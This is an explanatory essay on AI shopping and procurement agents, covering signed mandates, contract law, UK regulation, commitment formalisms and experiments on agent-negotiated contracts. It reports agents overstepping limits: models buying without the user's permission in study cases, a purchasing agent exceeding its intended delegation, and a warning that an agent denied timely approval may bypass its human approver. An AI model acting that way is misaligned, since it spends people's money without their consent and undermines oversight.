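A purchase leaves two mandates and two receipts, linked by their hashes. If size 41 arrives, the signed checkout shows that the shop sold size 42. If the shop accepted an order for size 43, the open mandate shows that it should have refused. If the agent chose the model the runner likes less, the documents are evidence against her, because she allowed both models.

Someone still has to bring the documents together. The agent and the shop hold the checkout mandate, while the payment companies normally see only the payment mandate. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates, how to retrieve them or how to decide a dispute. Card companies are working on part of this. EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent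 in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised.

A valid signature proves only that a particular key signed a particular text. The runner may not have read the text, understood "no returns" or noticed that the date applied only to payment. The agent drafts the mandate, so it may have misunderstood her request before she saw anything. She may then approve the draft as carelessly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands. If the agent's provider signed for her, the signature proves only that the provider's system reported asking her.

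The mandates also omit the conversation before the sale. If the shop's own AI agent promised free returns in a chat but the checkout terms exclude them, the signed record supports the shop. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still lacks a reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's purchase.

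### When people want the agent to ask

A purchase can stay within every signed limit even though the buyer would have wanted to approve it first. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) measured how often this might happen. They work at the research arm of ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion company.

The researchers used real customer reviews to build 270 cases, two-thirds about clothing and one-third about hotel rooms. Each case began with a shopper who had a recurring concern, such as shoes that run narrow, and a favourable offer. The product matched the shopper's taste, its description settled the concern, the price was normal, and the shopper could return it. The researchers then changed one or sometimes two features and kept the rest the same.

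Fifteen people judged the cases as if they were the shopper. For each, they chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the others 60 each, which gave 1,110 answers. Even when everything was favourable, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 answers. They chose to have the agent ask first in 33 and ruled out buying in 4. People allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50 per cent) than for clothes (25 per cent).

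The researchers gave sixteen AI models the same kinds of cases under five standing instructions. The results below are for clothing, and "went ahead" includes a few cases where the model only put the item in the basket.

| Setting | Instruction, in short | Went ahead when everything was favourable | Went ahead when product information was missing or contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy only if confident, and ask if in any doubt | 34% | 0% |
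| 2 | Buy if it clearly fits, and check when unsure | 63% | 0% |
| 3 | Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% | 22% |
| 4 | Buy the best match without checking back, if it looks suitable | 97% | 35% |
| 5 | Just buy the best match, and don't check | 97% | 36% |

In 60 per cent of the purchases with weak product information, the model had itself marked the information as missing or contradictory.

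In a separate test, the researchers looked only at cases where a person had not allowed an automatic purchase and measured how often each model bought anyway. They then gave the model a short list of rules derived from that person's answers and repeated the test.

| Model | Bought without permission | With the person's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
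| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 87% | 48% |

These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers told the models that the user wanted the purchase completed and did not want to hear from the agent unless truly necessary. Someone who had really given that instruction might accept more automatic purchases than the fifteen judges did. The judges were also playing a role with no money at stake, came from the researchers' own network, and often disagreed with one another. Two of them had co-written the paper and supplied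 30 per cent of the answers, though the main results held without their answers. All four companies that made the models have since released newer ones.

The comparison between kinds of limit is more useful than the exact rates. When the price was 20 per cent above the shopper's stated ceiling, the models went ahead in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Most people wanted the agent to ask about final sales, but under the loosest instruction the models went ahead with 83 per cent of non-returnable clothes and 90 per cent of non-refundable hotel rooms. AP2 has a built-in limit for price, which the models already kept to, but none for returns. Its list of allowed shops would help with another risk in the study, suspiciously cheap goods from unrated sellers.

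One of two remedies Shimizu and colleagues tried was a second, cheaper model that checked whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If it did not, the agent had to ask the shopper to confirm. This stopped every purchase with weak information. Under the loosest instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agent had asked every time. However, the checker read tidy summaries written for the experiment, and real product pages are messier.

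The other remedy was to learn each person's preferences. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase in other cases, with a median accuracy of 79 per cent. This is a modest gain over guessing each person's more common answer, which was right 68 per cent of the time in a related test. For the one person with enough answers to compare, preferences learned from clothes purchases were of little use in predicting answers about hotels. The runner would therefore have to answer dozens of questions about each kind of purchase, and the agent would still misjudge about one case in five.

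### When an agent's act binds its principal

Contract law determines whether the runner has to pay for shoes she did not want. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) proposed rules for such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change that. If the runner's agent buys the red pair when she would have preferred the blue, the law still treats the purchase as hers.

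As an exception, the shop cannot rely on the agent's action if the runner could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. If a fault makes her agent order 40 pairs, a shop that sees only the order might think she is buying for a running club. That would be hard to argue if the shop had received her mandate for one pair. Signed limits can therefore protect a buyer in court even if the shop's software fails to enforce them.

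The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI system involves a seller's chatbot. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

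Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case is well known, but its legal authority is limited because the tribunal handles small claims and does not set binding precedents. The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Still, the same reasoning would help the runner if a shop's agent promised free returns that the signed checkout ruled out. She would need her own copy of the chat, because AP2 does not preserve it.

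### What UK regulators expect

Many consumers already use AI agents to shop for them. Meta reported that 10 million people in the US downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days and that purchases through it averaged more than $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*).

On 30 October 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint statement through the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement describes the four regulators' current work on personal AI agents, how they will cooperate as use grows, and how existing law applies to these agents. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, had made the last point earlier that month, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for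 poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

The regulators followed up on 16 November with a letter to ministers that set out what they expect of companies launching such agents (DRCF (2026)). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore also criticises the government for having no public position on agents that use public services for citizens, where a mistake can be much harder to put right than a mistaken purchase.

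The CMA has given more specific guidance to shops that use their own agents, which involves a form of retrospective review. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA expects people to review these agents' work regularly, including prices, marketing, refunds and complaints, and to correct problems promptly.

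## A formal language for what parties owe each other

AP2's mandates record what a buyer authorised but do not track what the buyer and the shop still owe each other at each stage of a purchase. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, and colleagues have developed a notation for this since the late 1990s. Its basic unit is the **social commitment**, a promise from one party to another that software can record and reason about.

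Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, write a commitment with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes to hold. In the opening section's example, the supplier promised to cancel an order free of charge if the hospital asked within two hours:

C(supplier, hospital, hospital asks to cancel within two hours, supplier cancels free of charge)

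If a promise has no condition, the antecedent is simply "true", and the debtor owes the consequent from the start.

### The life of a commitment

The supplier creates the commitment at 22:00 by accepting the order, but does not yet have to cancel anything. If the pharmacist asks for a cancellation at 23:10, the antecedent holds and the commitment becomes **detached**, meaning the supplier now owes the cancellation unconditionally. The supplier discharges the commitment by cancelling, or violates it by dispatching the vials anyway. If midnight passes without a request, the commitment expires.

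The consequent needs a deadline too, because a supplier that has not cancelled could claim that it still will. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) describes a merchant whose commitment detaches if the customer pays within ten time units after a quote. The merchant violates the commitment if the goods do not ship within five time units after the payment.

Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines*, list four other ways to change or end a commitment.

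| Operation | Who performs it | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Debtor | The supplier withdraws its promise, usually making another one in compensation |
| Release | Creditor | The hospital tells the supplier that it no longer needs the right to cancel |
| Delegate | Debtor | The supplier passes its duty to the wholesaler that packs the orders |
| Assign | Creditor | The hospital passes its right to a clinic that takes over the order |

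In that paper, delegation ends the original commitment and creates a new one, so if the wholesaler fails to cancel, the hospital has no claim on the supplier. Singh's later version, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, also lets delegation suspend the original commitment, which then resumes if the wholesaler fails. This protects the hospital better, since it chose the supplier and may know nothing about the wholesaler.

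Releasing an AI service from a promise is harder to handle when the service made the promise in a group chat. Suppose a service promises a nurse that it will chase a late delivery, and a ward manager tells it not to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that "standing, not rank" should decide who can release the service, so the manager's seniority is not enough and the service should keep its promise until the nurse releases it. The paper's test environment is an artificial workplace with scripted replies, so it is weak evidence about how this would work in a real hospital.

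### Public duties and private decisions

A commitment specifies a result and leaves the debtor to decide how to achieve it. Chopra and Singh give the example of an American health insurer that must refund a mistaken payment within 30 days of notification. The duty is public, and the funding agency knows whom to hold to account. The insurer decides privately whether to pay on day 2 or day 29, and can use any software it likes. A hospital could likewise replace the model behind its ordering service without renegotiating with its supplier.

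Conventional protocols give software less freedom because they list the permitted messages in a fixed order. In Yolum and Singh's simplified version of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods such as software and documents, the merchant first sends the goods encrypted. The customer then pays, and the merchant sends a receipt that lets the customer decrypt the goods.

| Latest message | What the merchant owes | What the customer owes |
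|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a quote | Nothing | Nothing |
| Merchant sends a quote | The goods, if the customer promises to pay on delivery; a receipt, if the customer pays | Nothing |
| Customer accepts | The goods, now due; a receipt, if the customer pays | Payment, if the goods arrive |
| Merchant sends the encrypted goods | A receipt, if the customer pays | Payment, now due |
| Customer pays | A receipt, now due | Nothing |
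| Merchant sends the receipt | Nothing | Nothing |

The exchange can stop after the request or the quote, because at those points nobody owes anything unconditionally. If it stops after the goods arrive, the customer is in debt.

Software can work out each row from the meaning of the latest message, so the parties can depart from the usual order. For example, the merchant can send an unrequested quote as an advertisement, or send the goods first as a free trial. A customer who never accepted an offer owes nothing for the trial. A merchant that trusts a regular customer can send the receipt before the payment, and the customer still owes the money.

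The table also shows a risk to the customer, who has to pay while the goods are still encrypted. If the merchant then withholds the receipt, the record shows which party broke its promise, but the merchant still has the money.

### Who moves first

A simpler sale takes two reciprocal commitments:

- "I pay if you deliver": C(customer, merchant, merchant delivers, customer pays)
- "I deliver if you pay": C(merchant, customer, customer pays, merchant delivers)

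Two software agents that each wait for the other to act will get stuck under this arrangement, even though it looks fair. The customer's commitment detaches only on delivery, and the merchant's only on payment. Until one of these happens, neither party owes anything, and both can wait forever without violating a commitment. NetBill avoids this because the merchant sends the goods on the customer's promise to pay, rather than on payment.

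Yolum and Singh (2007), in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, turn this into a general method in which the parties take turns increasing their own risk a little. In their example, the customer values the goods at 2, a firm promise of the goods at 1 and a conditional promise at 0.5. The customer loses 1 by paying, 0.5 by making a firm promise to pay and 0.25 by making a conditional one. The values are reversed for the merchant, which gains up to 2 from payment and loses up to 1 from delivery.

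| Step | Value to the customer | Value to the merchant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have made conditional promises | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Merchant firmly promises to deliver | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Customer firmly promises to pay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Merchant delivers | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Customer pays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At each step, the party that moves loses a little and the other gains more. Yolum and Singh prove that the exchange will finish if every party makes some concession at every turn. That condition excludes the hardest case, in which neither party trusts the other. Yolum and Singh acknowledge that each party will then ask the other to go first and the deadlock will remain.

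The benefit of the extra steps also depends on how much a party loses by breaking a promise. A merchant that delivered the goods immediately after the first row would have a value of 0, the same as if it had only made a firm promise. But if the customer then disappears, a merchant that has delivered has lost the goods, while one that has only promised still has them and can break its promise. Firm promises therefore help if the loss from breaking one is smaller than the loss of the goods but large enough to deter people from doing it casually.

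An intermediary can help parties who do not trust each other. King and colleagues use an escrow service, which holds the customer's money until the goods ship:

- C(merchant, customer, customer pays the escrow service, goods ship)
- C(escrow service, merchant, merchant discharges the commitment above, escrow service transfers the money)

The customer still moves first, but the merchant cannot take the money and keep the goods. To protect the customer fully, the escrow service should also commit to refunding the payment if the merchant violates its commitment. Both parties now have to trust the escrow service, which is easier if it has a reputation to lose and does not profit from the sale.

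### Rules for a community of people and software

Commitments cover what a party must do, but a community also needs rules about what its members may and can do. Singh's 2013 paper on norms adds four relations to the model. Its main example is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which research institutions share sensors, underwater vehicles and data, and no institution has authority over the others.

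| Relation | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower will return an instrument within an hour of a request | The condition holds, but the borrower does not act |
| Authorisation | A colleague may use the instrument between 7 and 9 pm | The colleague acts when the condition does not hold |
| Prohibition | A borrower may not change the instrument's firmware | The borrower does it anyway |
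| Sanction | The owner will give a bad rating to a borrower who changes the firmware | None |
| Power | An administrator can admit a member by creating an account | The attempt fails |

Each relation has a subject, an object (the other party), an antecedent and a consequent. It also belongs to an organisation, which can hear complaints and punish members, for instance by expelling them.

The idea of power comes from legal theory. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides (Singh, 2025), defines it as the ability to change another agent's claims and duties. A party can have this ability without permission to use it. For example, the administrator must not create an account without approval from the membership department. If she does so anyway, the account works, although the organisation may later revoke it and punish her.

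An AI service with valid credentials and an instruction to ask first is in the same position. Suppose a provider runs the hospital's ordering service, and a pharmacist has to approve every order above £5,000. One way to write the rule, leaving out the organisation, is:

```
Power(provider, hospital, true, order placed)
Prohibition(provider, hospital,
    order above £5,000 and not approved, order placed)
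Sanction(provider, hospital,
    prohibition violated, month's fee withheld)
```

Under these rules, the service can still place an unapproved order for 4,000 vials. The order is valid, so the hospital has to pay the supplier, and it can then withhold the provider's fee. The hospital can instead put the approval into the power itself:

```
Power(provider, hospital,
    order of £5,000 or less, or approved, order placed)
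```

An unapproved order for 4,000 vials now has no effect, as long as the supplier's software checks for the approval. The norm describes a limit that this software enforces from outside.

Singh recommends that software block unauthorised actions inside a shared system, and that prohibitions backed by sanctions cover actions outside it, which the software cannot prevent. It is sometimes useful that people can break a prohibition. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks a ban on publishing data individually to warn the press about a hidden algae bloom, and the organisation excuses the breach because it protected public health.

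In both versions, the rules apply to the provider and not to its software, because the hospital can withhold a fee from a company but cannot punish a program. The hospital should also owe something in return:

```
Commitment(hospital, provider,
    order submitted for approval, pharmacist answers within an hour)
```

Without this commitment, the pharmacist could ignore every request and the wards could run out of the drug without anyone breaking a rule. Even with the commitment, a pharmacist who approves an order without reading it satisfies all of these norms.

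Singh evaluated the model by working through scenarios from the ocean project. This shows that the language can express such cases, but not that institutions using it would have fewer disputes or settle them faster.

### Promise theory

A rival account, promise theory, dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program that manages computers in data centres. Mark Burgess's *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies the theory to AI. The theory's basic rule is that "no agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself".

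An offer therefore has an effect only if the other party makes a matching promise to accept it. Suppose a provider promises to announce changes to its model by email, and the hospital promises to read notices in the provider's web portal. Both keep their promises, but the hospital never hears about a change because, in Burgess's terms, only the overlap between the offer and the acceptance takes effect, and these two promises don't overlap.

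Singh and Burgess both assume that parties can break their word, and both recognise the problem of who acts first. Burgess describes payment for a service as a loop of conditional promises, and concludes that one party has to start by acting unconditionally.

Singh and Burgess disagree about whether one party can create a commitment alone. In Singh's model, the debtor can create one without the creditor's acceptance. The disagreement is sharper over delegation. Under Yolum and Singh's definition, which does not mention the wholesaler's consent, the supplier can transfer its duty to the wholesaler. For Burgess, the wholesaler has to make its own promise, and the supplier can promise only to use the wholesaler. Singh's later rules are closer to Burgess's view, because they require a duty to originate in an act of the party that bears it.

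In Burgess's approach, the three parties need six sets of promises to assure a customer of delivery through a single intermediary. The number of sets grows roughly with the square of the number of intermediaries.

Singh and Burgess disagree most deeply about broken promises. In Singh's model, a debtor that fails to deliver has violated a commitment, and the creditor can complain and seek a sanction. Burgess rejects the idea that autonomous agents can trade obligations they "MUST fulfil". Under the **Downstream Principle**, the party that receives a promise has the final say over the outcome and is responsible for having relied on it. By this principle, a hospital let down by its only supplier should have arranged a second one. Burgess adds that blaming a chatbot for a bad answer does not help.

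This is sensible advice for a hospital planning its supplies, but a poor rule for deciding who pays, because it would have left the customer in the Air Canada case with nothing. Burgess accepts that law and social norms can assign blame, but does not include this in the theory. Singh's model is more useful in a dispute because it records who owed what to whom.

Burgess also warns that a service that has waited too long for a person's approval may treat that person as unreliable and get what it needs elsewhere. The paper presents no experiment on this. If the hospital had committed to answer within an hour, a longer delay would be its fault, but only the restriction on the service's power would stop it from ordering without approval.

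### Checking protocols and monitoring behaviour

Software called a model checker can check a protocol for mistakes before anyone uses it. It searches the possible sequences of messages for bad ones, such as a sale that ends while the customer still owes money. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) cites work by Telang and Singh that verified companies' joint processes against models built from standard patterns of commitments.

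Such checks become much harder when messages contain data, because an order can include any price or product name. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (Costantini, 2014) describes a method by Calvanese, De Giacomo and Montali that can verify these systems under certain conditions. The method uses a central agent that sees every message and keeps the record of commitments. Competing companies may not want to give anyone that much information.

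Proofs about commitments are also only as reliable as the rules they start from. Yolum and Singh proved that software can convert a set of commitments into a conventional step-by-step program that never does anything the commitments rule out. In *Enhancing Commitment Machines*, Winikoff, Liu and Harland nevertheless found several weaknesses in the framework and changed how it discharges commitments.

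Parties can break their promises even under a well-checked protocol, so someone also has to monitor what they do. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* gives the example of 2COMM, a system that records the parties' commitments and monitors compliance. Such a monitor could report, after the fact, that the supplier dispatched the vials at 23:30 despite a cancellation at 23:10.

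### When the parties see different messages

If the parties have no shared record, they can disagree in good faith about what they owe. In the escrow example, the customer's payment to the escrow service starts the merchant's five-unit deadline for shipping. The customer knows the deadline has started, but the merchant may not know that the customer has paid.

King and colleagues' method, Tosca, finds such gaps and adds messages to close them. Here, it has the customer forward the payment message to the merchant. Tosca guarantees that whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment is active, the debtor can reach the same conclusion. It also keeps the protocol free of deadlocks and inconsistent messages if the original was free of them.

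Parties who agree about messages may still disagree about the facts. For example, a dishonest customer could forward a payment message that the escrow service never received, so a real system would also need signed evidence of payment.

### Programming agents that follow a protocol

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) describes a way to build an agent in which the programmer writes only the agent's decisions, and a separate component called an adapter handles its messages.

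1. The adapter looks at the messages the agent has sent and received, and works out which ones it may send next.
2. It gives the agent's program these messages as forms with some blanks.
3. The program chooses which forms to complete and fills in the blanks.
4. The adapter checks the completed forms together and sends them only if they are consistent with each other and with the earlier messages.

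In one example, a buyer called Bob receives a quote of 5 for a bat. The adapter gives Bob's program one form for buying and another for rejecting the quote, and the program buys anything that costs less than 20. In another example, a faulty program completes both forms for the same quote, and the adapter sends neither.

Christie and colleagues prove that agents built with Kiko always comply with the protocol and can carry out any exchange it allows. Kiko works even on a network that loses messages or delivers them out of order. These results do not show that programmers make fewer mistakes with Kiko. Researchers could test this by having two groups of programmers build the same agents, one group with Kiko and one without, and counting the errors.

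A language model, instead of ordinary code, could in principle fill in the forms, and the adapter would enforce the protocol from outside the model. The adapter could not check whether the purchase was a good idea. The model might buy a bat for 19 that Bob did not want, even though every message was valid. The seller could also send all the right messages and never ship the bat.

### Understanding, meaning and remedies

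The notation records what a language model committed to, but not whether the model understood it. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* separates social commitments from "psychological" ones, which concern an agent's attachment to its own intentions. If a shopping agent sends "accept", the commitment exists even if the model misread the terms or chose the word for some unrelated reason. This is practical, because a merchant cannot inspect the customer's model. But it makes the record of a commitment poor evidence that the agent will keep it.

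Someone also has to translate what the parties wrote into formal terms. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older systems, whose norms were explicit and machine-readable, with language-model agents, whose norms developers rarely express in formal logic. If a shop's chatbot writes "we'll sort you out if they don't fit", it might be offering a refund, an exchange or just sympathy. A proof about the commitment is useless if the translation is wrong. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explores having models reason about norms directly from text and images, so nobody has to encode them by hand. That would remove the translation step, but also the explicit rules that a model checker needs.

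Some important communication involves no promise. Costantini describes a university that looks up applicants' school rankings in a local government file before deciding whom to admit. An applicant could lose a place because of a wrong entry, even though neither the university nor the government has broken a commitment to anyone.

A recorded violation does not determine the remedy. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists formally modelling accountability norms, including those for choosing sanctions and remedies, as future work. It suggests that in complex cases, judging what happened and choosing a remedy may be closer to creative work than to a search for the best solution. If the supplier dispatches the vials after a valid cancellation, the notation shows that it broke its promise. Whether the supplier owes the hospital a refund, the cost of destroying the surplus or both still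 depends on a contract or a court ruling.

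## Contracts between companies whose agents negotiate and act

Singh's notation can record what a supplier owes a hospital, but business partners often have to change what they owe each other during a job. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, a November 2026 paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, proposes contracts that companies' AI agents can negotiate, amend and close. Software stores every version of a contract and keeps a ledger of what each company still owes.

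### Authority to act and obligations to others

*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a **delegation contract** as a formal specification of an agent's scope, authority, constraints and duration, how its principal can revoke the delegation, and who is accountable. Its example is a purchasing agent that stays within its technical permissions but still does more than its company meant to delegate.

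A **collaboration contract** sets out what independent companies owe one another, and how they will handle amendments, breaches and disputes.

Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders 90 parts on Monday. On Tuesday the purchasing manager decides the agent pays too much and revokes its authority. The agent can't place another order, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the 90 parts if they arrive as agreed. The supplier may already have turned away other customers to make the parts. To cancel the order, the manufacturer has to use an exit clause or negotiate with the supplier, just as it would after dismissing a human buyer.

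The two contracts are also separate in the other direction. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, an October paper from the same group, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a supplier's promise to a customer does not let the customer's agent exercise rights inside the supplier's organisation. If the manufacturer replaces its agent, the new agent needs its own grant of authority, but the existing order remains in force.

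### How a proposal becomes binding

In the November paper's main example, a buyer wants 100 units, would accept as few as 80, and has a budget of 1,000 in an invented currency.

1. The buyer's agent opens a negotiation and invites a supplier and a carrier.
2. The supplier's agent offers 90 units at 10 each. It can state that the supplier is able to commit to at least 90 without revealing its exact stock, its costs or its other customers' orders.
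3. The carrier's agent offers a transport window.
4. The agents exchange proposals and counterproposals until they have a draft. It covers 90 units for 900, transport, an inspection, and payment after the buyer accepts the goods.
5. Software checks the draft against the budget, each agent's authority and other fixed limits.
6. Each company confirms the draft. Its confirmation includes a hash of the text, so it applies to that exact wording and no other.
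7. When all three have confirmed, the contract takes effect. The ledger now lists the supplier's duty to deliver, the carrier's duty to transport the goods and the buyer's duty to pay.

Nobody owes anything under the contract until the last step. An agent does not bind its company by writing "accept" in a chat or by failing to reply. "We can go faster if the buyer pays extra" is only an offer. If the carrier moves its window by a day after the buyer has confirmed, the hash changes and the buyer has to confirm again. This prevents three companies from each approving a slightly different deal.

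Preparations can cost money even if the negotiation fails. For example, a buyer that has separately ordered an inspection may still have to pay the inspector.

In simplified notation, the rule for the first version is:

```
activate(version 1) only if
    no version has ever taken effect
    and version 1 is valid now
    and every required company
        has confirmed hash(version 1)
```

A version of the contract is valid if its terms are complete, the agents have the necessary authority, it respects the fixed limits, and it specifies what evidence will prove performance. Software works out which companies have to confirm it, so an agent cannot leave one out.

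The confirmation must come from the company's own approval system, not from the negotiating agent. The paper lets each company choose how that system decides, so approval may come from a purchasing manager or only from an automatic rule. The procedure therefore guarantees the company's consent but not human review. It also fails if the approval system accepts a proposal in which the agent itself has written "no consent needed".

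Agents can miss a deal that their principals would accept. In 72 simulated cases, agents that treated the target quantity as a strict minimum wrongly declared 57 per cent of the deals impossible in the first round, and only 43 per cent of cases ended correctly. When the researchers told the agents the real minimum and said they could reduce the quantity, 99 per cent ended correctly. Giving them the same information later, when they were repairing a failed draft, did not help, because many had already given up. The buyer in the example should therefore tell its agent at the start that 80 units would be enough.

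The supplier's limited disclosure also worked in simulation. In all 200 procurement cases, simple statements such as "we can supply at least 90" led to the right outcome, as did exact figures. But the statements came from a trusted simulated source, so the test does not cover a supplier that lies about its capacity.

### When the road closes

After the contract takes effect, a road closure makes the original delivery date unrealistic. The carrier's agent proposes a later date, or faster transport for an extra fee. The original contract stays in force until all the affected companies agree to an amendment. Without this rule, the carrier might work to the new date while the buyer still expected the old one and the supplier relied on the original payment terms.

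The amendment has to deal with every obligation on the ledger. The companies can:

- carry it over unchanged
- discharge it because the debtor has performed it
- excuse it under an exception in the contract, such as one for events outside anyone's control
- record it as breached
- waive it, if the company entitled to the performance agrees

A changed obligation is not carried over. The companies have to dispose of the old one and create a new one. The buyer and its partners might agree on this amendment:

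| Obligation | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Supplier delivers 90 units by the original date | The buyer waives it, and the supplier takes on a new duty with a later date |
| Carrier transports them by the original date | Waived and replaced in the same way |
| Buyer pays 900 after accepting the goods | Carried over unchanged |
| Buyer pays a fee for faster transport | New, so the buyer has to confirm it |

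The payment is the easiest obligation to forget because it is not due until the buyer accepts the goods. In the terms of the previous section, the payment commitment exists but has not yet detached. An agent that lists only what is due now will leave it out. If its draft replaced the original contract, the supplier would still have to deliver but would have no right to payment under the current version. The software therefore takes the list of obligations from the ledger and rejects any amendment that omits one.

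```
amend(version n to version n+1) only if
    version n is the current version
    and version n+1 directly follows it
    and version n+1 is valid now
    and every outstanding obligation
        has a permitted outcome
    and every affected company has confirmed
        hash(version n+1, all outcomes)
```

The hash covers the outcomes as well as the new terms, so the supplier cannot approve a new date without also approving what happens to its payment. The software then replaces the old version in a single step, which prevents a partial amendment.

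Even under these conditions, the companies may not agree. If the buyer refuses the new date, the old deadline still applies and the carrier will probably miss it. Whether the carrier is then at fault depends on the contract's exceptions. If the contract allowed two extra days after a confirmed transport disruption, the carrier could use them without negotiating an amendment. A change that doesn't affect any promise in the contract, such as a different machine in the supplier's factory, needs no amendment either.

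### Testing the protections one at a time

The researchers tested five sets of protections in simulated procurement and manufacturing. For each set, they ran 100 cases twice, once with all the protections and once with some removed, for a total of 1,000 runs. Half the cases were ordinary, and half contained a trap, such as an omitted obligation or an out-of-date document. A run counted as correct if the ledger ended in the right state.

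| Protection removed | Trap cases correct with all protections | Trap cases correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the list of obligations from the ledger | 37 of 50 (74%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Keeping conditional obligations on the list before they fall due | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Replacing old obligations with new ones in a single step | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Requiring every affected company to sign before closure | 31 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
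| Several at once, including the ledger list | 30 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first supports the rule that an agent should not choose which obligations an amendment covers. The rule did not make ordinary cases harder, since 30 of 50 ended correctly with or without it.

The second difference is in the wrong direction, and it concerns the protection that keeps the supplier's payment from disappearing. The records are not detailed enough to explain why. The protection may have blocked legitimate progress, or agents without it may have taken unsafe shortcuts.

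A follow-up with 40 new cases found a possible cause. None of its 40 runs testing this protection ended correctly, whether or not the protection was in place. The agents' first request to confirm a new freight fee always named the buyer, while most of their drafts named the carrier as the company entitled to the fee. The simulator rejected the mismatch and would not issue a corrected confirmation, so the agents failed before the protection could affect the result. The argument for keeping unpaid obligations on the list is still sound, but no experiment supports it yet.

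There are also reasons for caution about the 74 per cent figure. In the follow-up, 9 of 10 trap cases ended correctly both with and without the ledger list, though ten cases are too few to overturn the main result. The researchers had discarded a first run of 400 episodes because the agents lacked a tool they needed, then reused the same business cases. In the last row of the table, agents did better without several protections, including the ledger list. That difference could be chance, and each row uses different cases, but it gives reason to doubt that adding checks always improves the outcome.

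### Why most negotiations stalled

Another experiment compared two versions of the system on 477 cases. One managed the whole contract in a single program and the other used separate modules with the same functions. They produced 53 and 54 correct results, or about 11 per cent each. Both versions shared some code, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems that different teams build independently.

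The low success rate is more informative than the tie. In more than 90 per cent of runs, the agents never attempted the action the case was designed to test. They often tried to put a contract into effect before every company had confirmed it, or revised the draft and had to start collecting confirmations again. Contracts took effect in only 19 runs of one version and 77 of the other.

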